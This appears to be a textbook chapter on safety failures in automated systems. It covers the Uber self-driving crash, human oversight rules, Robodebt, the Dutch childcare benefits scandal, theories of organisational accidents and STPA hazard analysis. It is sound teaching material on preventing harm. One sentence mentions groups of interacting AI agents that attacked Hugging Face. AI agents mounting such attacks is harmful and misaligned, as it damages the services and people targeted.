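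### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

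| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
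| 0.02 | Disengaged when she took the wheel | Began to steer |

The software had more than four seconds to predict Herzberg's path. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The design relied on the operator during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began. Even after the delay, the software wouldn't brake hard to soften a crash that its maximum allowed braking couldn't prevent, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

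Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put the phone. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. So human monitoring could have worked that night. Vasquez knew how to drive and could take control at any moment by steering or braking.

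Several of Uber's decisions had left her attention as the only safeguard. Each car used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave the operators a tablet that made recording simpler. Uber also removed the second person, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she was using a phone.

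The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path across the road. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the true figures might be less favourable.

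Uber had reason to know that its operators weren't always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used video from cameras pointed at them to catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also resolved a real technical conflict between its radars and Volvo's emergency braking by changing the radars' frequency, so the braking could stay on.

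### Blame and control

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver could face charges. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and that in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

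People in such jobs can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

The term fits Vasquez only in part. She decided where to look, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But she didn't decide to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's braking or delay the emergency response. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. Whatever she deserved, punishing Vasquez didn't put a second operator back in the car, and the next operator would have faced the same long stretches in which nothing happened.

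Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also accepts that operators don't always take the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about it.

An officer at the welfare office would be easier to blame. If the cleaner is evicted and a newspaper finds out, the officer's name is on the decision, but the file may not include the rule that gave the officer five minutes to make it.

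### Oversight rules that make a bad system acceptable

Green thinks oversight rules themselves help shift blame in this way. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which he argues the evidence doesn't support. If he is right, the rules fail to protect people, and they also make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when the system does harm.

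Suppose the welfare ministry would never approve a model that wrongly refused 1,600 people a year, but approves this one because an officer will check every flag. If the office would otherwise have run the model without review, the five-minute check prevents 800 wrongful refusals a year. If it would otherwise have kept its old procedure, the ministry adopted the model only because of the promised check, and it should compare the 800 wrongful refusals that remain with the number under the old procedure.

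The reply to Green is that some human review does catch errors. HMRC's payroll check caught them in the pilot, and coaching at Penda Health helped halve the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. These examples don't show that every oversight rule works. HMRC's check wasn't kept in its original place during the rollout, and Penda's randomised trial didn't establish that patients did better. But they do count against the general claim that people can't oversee automated systems.

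Green's proposal leaves room for cases where human review makes a system safer. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a say before they adopt the algorithm. Defenders of human review should welcome the demand for evidence, since good review would meet it. The case for putting the burden of proof on the agency is strong, because the agency chooses the staffing and can measure the results, while a claimant sees only the decision letter.

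### Conditions an assessor can test

An assessor at the welfare office could start by mixing invented claims into the officers' ordinary work, some flagged by mistake and some flagged correctly. If officers clear 90 of 100 mistaken flags, their true rate probably lies between about 83% and 94%. The assessor should also count how many correct flags they clear, to rule out that they are clearing flags at random, and repeat the test after a few months and after every change to the model. To check for lost skill, the office can regularly hide the flags on some files and see whether the officers' unaided decisions are getting worse.

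The office's records can show how long officers spend on a file during the busiest week, which may be much less than the time officially allowed. The assessor should also find out whether officers can get information the model lacked, such as a current payslip, before the payment stops. Whether officers are free to overrule the model is harder to measure. A low rate of overruling could mean that the model is good or that officers are afraid to overrule it, so the assessor needs to compare that rate with the results on the planted claims. The assessor could also time how long officers take to clear a flag and to uphold one, and ask whether those who clear many flags miss their targets.

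Finally, the assessor should ask what else would prevent the harm if the reviewer missed the mistake. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing on its roads. Google's self-driving programme had gone further and stopped trying to build a car that hands control to a person in the hardest situations, because it concluded that it couldn't reasonably solve that problem. The welfare office still needs officers, but it can keep paying the cleaner until somebody has spoken to her employer, so that she can still pay her rent if an officer misses a mistake.

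## How organisations cause a working system to do harm

The welfare office can keep paying the cleaner while an officer makes enquiries only if its managers will spend the money. Such decisions can affect claimants more than the software does, and the people who make them may never meet a claimant. The Australian and Dutch governments wrongly demanded money from very large numbers of people. Much of the software worked as its designers intended, and officials in both countries had received warnings.

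### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients that they had been overpaid. Many of them owed nothing. The software was simple automation that compared two sets of records and did a division, with no machine learning. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

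Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid them, had long compared the income recipients declared with the annual income employers reported to the tax office. When the two differed, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain large overpayments. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff time as possible. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

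If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. He truthfully declares no income while he is on benefit. The software calculates

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

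and treats him as having earned that much in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he had no pay. To keep the sums simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$100 a fortnight. The department would then conclude that it had overpaid him by

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

With the scheme's 10% penalty, it would demand A$6,435. He owes nothing.

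Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert report for the Royal Commission, which its author summarised in The Conversation, found that such steady earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. The mistakes also didn't cancel out, because people mostly claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, and an annual average tends to exaggerate their income in those fortnights.

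#### The reversed burden of proof

Officers used to gather evidence before concluding that someone owed money. After the change, the recipient had to disprove the debt, which sometimes involved wages from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business.

The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It sent the letters to whatever address it had on file, though many former recipients had moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. Some people who logged in confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that the software would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. Many first heard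 of their debt from a debt collector.

#### The warnings

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. Before the scheme began, its lawyers doubted that averaging was legal, and these doubts recurred.

| When | Warning | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new legislation was necessary |
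| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme in the media |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined whether the scheme was legal | Officials gave him a false explanation, and he reported that the scheme followed the law |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them | Human Services corrected those cases and kept averaging |
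| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said averaging couldn't establish a debt in a case before the Federal Court | Human Services recalculated that debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

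The tribunal decisions could have ended the scheme early. By law, the head of Social Services had to apply policy with due regard to them, and the departments could have appealed if they disagreed. Instead, Human Services followed each decision only for the person who had appealed and kept using the same method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients couldn't easily learn that someone had already won with the same argument.

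The departments' lawyers provided little protection. The commissioner found the in-house legal teams "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). In 2017 one of these teams produced advice supporting averaging "as a last resort" without citing any legislation or case law.

The Royal Commission referred six people for investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both former senior officials, had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had misled Social Services in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the remaining four, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as minister and later became prime minister.

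#### Numbers affected and compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, perhaps because many people received a demand but never paid. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the inquiry found that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

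A 2020 settlement of the Robodebt class action included A$112 million in compensation. After an inquiry uncovered new evidence, the Australian government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million, or up to A$548 million with legal and administrative costs. That settlement was approved in June 2026, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In August the litigation funder appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). About 125,000 people will share the compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

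### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, introduced a model that scored applications for the benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Parents with high scores faced additional checks by a civil servant. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. A news article in the AI Incident Database reports that low income was another, and that the tax authority chose the criteria itself.

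The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face supervisory action (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch*, 2022).

Officials also singled out people with foreign backgrounds without using the model. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed a tax office employee keeping records on parents with dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2019). A daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them people with foreign backgrounds. The tax office also kept a secret list of 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, some of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefit. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that grounds for suspicion included having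 a second nationality and donating to mosques, and that the government has acknowledged that institutional racism played a part. The privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over the childcare case and the finance ministry €3.7 million over the list (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

A check could do serious damage over a small mistake because the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could have to repay the entire year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share, she could owe €10,000.

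Parents could appeal, but their appeals failed because the Raad van State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the head of the privacy regulator calls the court's rulings against parents "of an unprecedented seriousness". An independent court can correct an agency that breaks a rule, but it offers little protection from a harsh rule it thinks the law requires.

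Managers had little reason to stop, because politicians wanted them to be tough on fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had created hype. BTW Media's summary of the inquiry adds that the laws gave the agencies implementing them little leeway.

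| What happened to parents | What caused it |
|---|---|
| The tax authority picked them for checks | The model, and officials' own records and suspicions |
| Officials treated mistakes as fraud | The agency's practice, under political pressure |
| They had to repay a whole year's benefit | The law, as the tax authority read it |
| They lost on appeal | The Raad van State's agreement with that reading |

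### Whether a more accurate model would have prevented the harm

Only the top row of that table concerns the model. A model that didn't use nationality could have spread the checks more fairly, and a more accurate one could have sent fewer innocent parents for checks. But greater accuracy could also have increased the total harm. Suppose the tax authority checks 1,000 parents a year, and 300 of them have made a €200 mistake. A better model finds 600 such parents among the 1,000 it selects. The number of parents checked for no reason falls from 700 to 400, but under the all-or-nothing rule the authority now demands €6 million instead of €3 million, although the amount parents owe has risen only from €60,000 to €120,000. The model would be better at finding inaccurate applications, as intended, but the authority would ruin twice as many families.

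Robodebt had no model to improve. Even if the department had used one to choose whom to pursue, and 95 out of every 100 people chosen had been overpaid, the department would still have calculated their debts by averaging, so many of the demands would have been for the wrong amount. The other five people would still have had to find old payslips.

With the actual pay for each fortnight, the department could have calculated each debt correctly. It had the power to get this information from employers, and its officers used to do so. But asking employers took staff time, and the scheme was supposed to save money by avoiding that.

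### Four accounts of organisational failure

Researchers who study accidents disagree about why organisations let things like this happen, and therefore about what would prevent it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex in his sense if its parts can interact in ways that nobody foresees, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies.

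Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she wrote that engineers had seen damage to the seals after earlier flights. Because those flights had ended safely, people gradually came to see the damage as acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Kroll and colleagues point out that a few engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode their warnings.

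The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen put more emphasis on cost and effort. Managers try to save money and workers try to save time, and every small saving brings the work nearer to a boundary beyond which accidents become likely. Nobody can see exactly where the boundary is, so an organisation may learn that it has crossed it only when an accident happens. The accident researcher Sidney Dekker calls this "drift into failure". Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts overlap, but they differ on an honest manager with plenty of money. She would have no reason to drift in Rasmussen's account, but in Vaughan's she could still launch with damaged seals if she had learned to think of the damage as normal.

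The fourth account began with organisations that do dangerous work but have few accidents. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California studied several of these, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, such organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, have people cross-check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system instead of looking for someone to punish.

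Perrow thought that accidents in some systems were inevitable and that redundancy could make things worse, while the high-reliability researchers thought that good practice, including redundancy, could keep those systems safe. A good safety record can't easily settle the argument. An organisation with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so we would expect a decade of safe operation even if Perrow were right.

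Perrow's account only partly fits Robodebt. The system was tightly coupled, since an unanswered letter led automatically to a debt, but it wasn't complex, because anyone could have found the error with a calculator. Perrow's account may fit groups of interacting AI agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face, much better than it fits welfare software.

Drift describes HMRC's Child Benefit scheme well, because moving the payroll check was an understandable response to a shortage of experienced staff. Robodebt didn't drift in this way, because the error was there from the beginning.

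Part of Robodebt looks like the normalisation of deviance, because an occasional workaround became the standard method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after thorough enquiries had failed. Two of the officials who developed Robodebt honestly believed that averaging automatically whenever someone didn't reply was no different in principle.

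The deception doesn't fit any of the four accounts well. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that people in a system act in good faith and do their best with the information they have. This is a sensible starting point, because an investigation that looks only for wrongdoers tends to leave the rest of the system unchanged. But the Ombudsman had the authority to expose the problem in 2017, and officials misled him. Robodebt would not have lasted as long as it did without both ordinary mistakes and a few dishonest people.

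### Six patterns in older disasters

Kroll and colleagues draw on this research to describe six patterns that they think AI developers and users are repeating.

Organisations can cause harm by misjudging risk. They may estimate the chance that each part fails, multiply the estimates and get a number small enough to ignore. If two checks each miss 1% of errors, multiplying gives a one in 10,000 chance that both will miss an error. But if the same tired officer does both, she may miss the same errors twice, and the true figure could be close to one in 100. People can also overlook a risk while they are looking for it. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health services used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model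 underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but didn't see that predicting costs had introduced it.

Incentives do damage by directing effort towards whatever the organisation rewards, such as growth or savings. Safety work adds cost and delay, so people neglect it or fill in the forms without reducing the risk. The paper's examples include Boeing's commercial pressure to downplay the changes in the 737 MAX. The expected savings created a similar pressure in Robodebt, since going back to officers and employers would have cost most of the money the scheme was meant to bring in.

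A constant rush makes this worse. When a project is late, people save time by cutting work that won't be missed immediately, such as testing. At Chernobyl, the operators postponed a safety test by many hours so that the plant could keep supplying factories that were trying to meet their quotas. A late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor's condition had become. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt less than five weeks after a minister approved its further development. In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating its pilots or testing the online forms on users.

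Organisations also suppress bad news. Staff learn that managers don't want to hear about problems, particularly ones without a solution, so the information never reaches anyone who could act on it. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test that showed the bank would be in trouble if interest rates rose. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it collapsed. Australia's Department of Human Services never took delivery of a critical report on Robodebt that it had commissioned from the consultancy PwC.

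The remaining patterns are believing that safe components make a safe system and pushing responsibility onto operators. Even without its many bugs, Robodebt would have used correct annual totals, divided them correctly and billed people for money they didn't owe. Early factory owners blamed workers for their injuries until designers started building machines that wouldn't run without the guard in place. The Uber crash is one of the paper's modern examples of blaming operators. Robodebt went further and pushed the work onto recipients, so someone who couldn't produce a payslip from 2011 appeared to be at fault for not cooperating.

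### How far the evidence applies to AI

These patterns are about how people manage a technology, so it is not surprising that they appear in both welfare cases, even though one system used a learned model and the other only arithmetic. They are therefore likely to appear wherever a public agency uses AI to make similar decisions.

The evidence is thinner for companies that develop AI. For these companies, Kroll and colleagues mostly list conditions, such as safety reviewers who can't veto a release, rather than harms that investigators have traced to those conditions. The examples may still be good reasons for concern, but nobody has examined decisions inside an AI company as thoroughly as the Royal Commission examined Robodebt, with 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents.

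Organisations using AI will probably learn more slowly from their mistakes than airlines do. An aircraft crash is obvious, and investigators can recover the flight recorder. A false debt looks just like a real one until somebody disproves it, so a welfare agency can do harm for years without an event that forces it to investigate. Software companies also often keep poor records of why they changed a system's goals or requirements, according to Kroll and colleagues.

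An airline also loses money and passengers after a crash, whereas the Australian government initially gained money from wrongful debts. High-reliability practices may therefore be hard to transfer. Kroll and colleagues offer a more hopeful example from large internet companies, where engineers and management agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of time a service may be unavailable. If the service uses up its budget, the company delays new features. Managers can override this, but the process deliberately makes it difficult.

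The welfare office could adopt the same idea by agreeing to stop acting on new flags if it wrongly suspends more than, say, 20 people in a month. Internet companies have a commercial reason to respect their error budgets because they lose money when their services go down, but the office would save money by ignoring its limit. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with an organisation's interests, pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulation.

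### The hindsight objection

These explanations all come after the event, and a critic could say that they would fit any failure. Almost every large organisation has deadlines, budgets and people who don't like bad news, so investigators will find all three when a project goes wrong, but nobody looks for them in projects that go well. Having four accounts makes it even easier to explain any failure, because a failure that doesn't fit one may fit another.

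Knowing the outcome can also make a missed question look more obvious than it was. The Royal Commission criticised Morrison for not asking why Social Services had apparently dropped its view that the scheme needed new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, noting that the proposal was one of 51 in a single budget submission and that ministers normally relied on their departments to have settled such questions. It thought he would probably have received a reassuring answer even if he had asked.

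The objection is weaker where people gave the warning beforehand. Social Services' lawyers identified the problem with averaging before Robodebt began, and the pilots showed that most people wouldn't respond. We don't need hindsight to say that officials should have acted on this information. But we can't say how well ignored warnings predict harm without knowing how often agencies ignore similar advice and no harm follows.

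For example, suppose 5% of government programmes cause serious harm, and that 90% of the harmful programmes were rushed, but so were 80% of the others. Rushing then barely distinguishes harmful programmes from the rest. Now suppose officials ignored a tribunal ruling against their method in half of the harmful programmes but in only 2% of the others.

| Warning sign | Share of harmful programmes | Share of other programmes | Chance of serious harm if the sign is present |
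|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed schedule | 90% | 80% | About 6% |
| Ignored tribunal ruling | 50% | 2% | About 57% |

A rushed schedule barely changes the original 5% estimate, even though almost every failure had one. Only half the failures involved an ignored ruling, but a minister who learned of one would have a good reason to stop the programme.

To find the real figures, researchers would need to define the warning signs precisely, look for them in many programmes before anyone knows how those programmes turn out, and include the ones that go well. "Poor culture" is too vague for this, since people who know about a failure can always find some. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't, and that they have a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials. An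 outside auditor could count the overdue drafts and the rulings that never reached anyone senior.

An organisation can also make predictions about its own plans. Kroll and colleagues recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons. This helps people mention doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. The predictions are most useful when they include a number, because the team can later check whether they were right.

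HMRC could have made such a prediction about its Child Benefit scheme. If the 12% of matches that the payroll check removed in the pilot were all eligible claimants, leaving out the check would reduce the ineligible share from 54% to about 0.88 × 54%, or 48%. The actual share in the rollout was 38%, so the prediction would have explained less than half of the fall. A team that had predicted 48% would have known from the first few hundred results that something else was also wrong.

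## How to find hazards and argue that a deployment is safe

A premortem brings out only what its participants happen to think of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, is a more systematic way to search for hazards. Once an organisation knows its hazards, it can write a safety case to argue that it has them under control.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

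Older methods focus on parts that can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the components, the ways each could fail and what would happen next. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For example, they might trace a burst tank to metal weakened by corrosion, and the corrosion to moisture in the tank. If engineers know how likely each failure is, they can combine these probabilities to estimate the risk for the whole system.

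This approach suits tanks better than systems with a lot of software and people in them. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars stopped the Washington state ferries. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, so the ferries' motion disabled the cars, which then had to be towed. The device worked as designed, so an engineer looking for ways it could break would not have found the problem.

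At the welfare office, failure analysis would find that the tax feed could go down or that a server could corrupt the scores. Both matter, and an STPA would cover them too. But the cleaner can lose her benefit even when all the equipment is working.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, plus many more, and cost less. They developed STPA, and this is their own summary of the evidence.

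### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The first step is to define the losses and hazards. Suppose the office's analysts start with one loss, an eligible person left without income. The hazard is that the office has stopped an eligible person's payment. This hazard is broader than a suspension based on an unchecked flag, because an officer can check a flag and still get it wrong. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", since "unsafe suspension" doesn't specify which suspensions to prevent.

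The analysts invert the hazard to get a safety constraint: the office must not stop a payment while the person is eligible. They add a second constraint in case the first is violated. If the office does stop such a payment, it must notice and restore the money before the person misses her rent.

In the second step, the analysts model the control structure, meaning which people or systems can direct which others, and what information each receives about the results.

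| Controller | What it decides | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The rules of evidence and the savings target | Money saved and number of refusals |
| Office manager | How many files an officer must finish in a day | Number of files finished |
| Model's owner, an employee of the office | The score at which the model flags a claim, and what changes to request from the software company | Which flags the officers upheld |
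| Officer | Whether to stop, continue or restore a payment | The flag, the file, and replies from claimants and employers |
| Appeal tribunal | Whether the office must restore a payment | The evidence from both sides |

Nobody in the top three rows learns whether the people the office refused were eligible. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the structure sometimes makes a flaw like this obvious. The drawing shows only which channels exist, not whether people obey instructions or report accurately. The later steps cover how those channels could go wrong.

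### Four ways to act unsafely

The third step is to identify unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Stopping a payment is unsafe only in some situations, so the analysts have to write down which ones. They should describe the true situation instead of the officer's beliefs about it. For example, they should write "The officer stops payment while the claimant is eligible" rather than "The officer stops payment because she thinks the claimant is lying", since the second version includes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

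An action can be unsafe because it isn't taken when needed, is taken when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. The office can turn each unsafe action into a constraint on whoever is responsible for it.

| Type | Unsafe action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No officer clears an eligible claimant's flag by the deadline, so the office refuses her claim by default | The office must keep paying until an officer has made a decision |
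| Wrongly given | An officer stops payment to an eligible claimant whose wage record is out of date | An officer must confirm the wages before stopping payment on a record more than two weeks old |
| Mistimed | An officer stops payment to an eligible claimant who still has time to reply | An officer must not stop payment until the reply period has ended |
| Wrong duration | An officer keeps a suspension in place after the employer has confirmed that the claimant is eligible | An officer must restore payment within one working day of receiving proof |

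Duration matters only for actions that continue over time, such as suspending a payment. If the analysts treated stopping and restoring the payment as separate commands, they would record a suspension that lasts too long as a payment restored too late.

STPA is a worst-case method, so the analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists. For example, the cleaner can appeal a wrongful suspension, and she won't be without income for long if she receives the letter and the tribunal sits quickly. The analysts assume that she doesn't receive the letter, so they still list the suspension.

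### Tracing a suspension to a staff target

In the fourth step, the analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. For example, they ask why the officer would stop the cleaner's payment because of an out-of-date wage record when a phone call could show that the cleaner is eligible.

She did phone, but nobody answered. Her manager expects 14 finished files a day, based on half an hour per file over seven hours. A file waiting for an employer to call back doesn't count as finished, but a file with a stopped payment does. The manager sees 14 finished files and concludes that the reviews are going well.

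The cleaner appeals and wins. The tribunal sends its decision to the officer, who restores the payment and puts the decision in the cleaner's file, so the model's owner never sees it. The owner receives a monthly list of the flags that officers upheld, and the cleaner's flag is on it. When the software company retrains the model, it uses the flags on that list as examples of correct ones. The new version treats late wage records as an even stronger sign of ineligibility and flags more people like her.

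Someone who had studied only how the model can fail would probably have overlooked both the target and the missing copy of the tribunal's decision. Robodebt had a similar gap, since officials applied each tribunal decision only to the person who had appealed.

The office can now add constraints on people other than the officer. The manager must give officers credit for a file that is waiting for evidence. The appeals team must send every reversal to the model's owner within a week, and the owner must correct the training examples and look for other claims with the same problem.

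The analysts also look for correct decisions that have no effect. Suppose the officer lifts a suspension on the 3rd of the month, but the payment software restores benefits only on the 30th, a delay that more training for officers would not fix.

### What studies of AI systems found

Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon tried STPA on three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*. One was a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, another set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third was a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that STPA's four steps worked for these systems with only a few adaptations. The losses they identified went well beyond injury and, for the storyboards, included loss of creativity and diversity.

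Missing feedback between teams was a common cause of trouble in all three. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, and they have no established way to tell that group about problems. The analysis also showed that an AI system's place in the control structure can depend on a hospital's rules. The sepsis alarm gives doctors information if they may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it.

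de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a system much closer to the invented office. A Dutch city, which they don't name, publishes a register of the algorithms it uses. One of them, Avola, applies welfare law as a set of rules and recommends whether an applicant is eligible. It doesn't use machine learning. Eight people from the city, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups took part in the study. Six of them marked what was missing from a map based mostly on the register, and the researchers used the results for an STPA.

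In one of their scenarios, an out-of-date record produces a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker accepts it because she thinks Avola simply applies the law. The applicant complains, but the complaint goes to the same caseworker. The city doesn't track Avola's error rate, so nobody may notice that several complaints share a cause, and nobody asks the developer for a change. The city's own impact assessment included a question about measuring errors, and staff had answered that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

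These scenarios could happen, but the researchers did not see any of them happen and found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. However, nobody could have worked out the scenarios from the register alone, because it recorded that the city had carried out impact assessments without including the findings.

Neither study shows that STPA prevents harm, because neither compared it with another method on the same system or followed the systems to see which hazards occurred.

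### Cost, judgement and missing probabilities

A full analysis takes time and expertise. For the storyboards alone, the lead researcher held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A small welfare office might be able to map only the control structure, but in the invented case that would have been enough to find that tribunal decisions never reach the model's owner.

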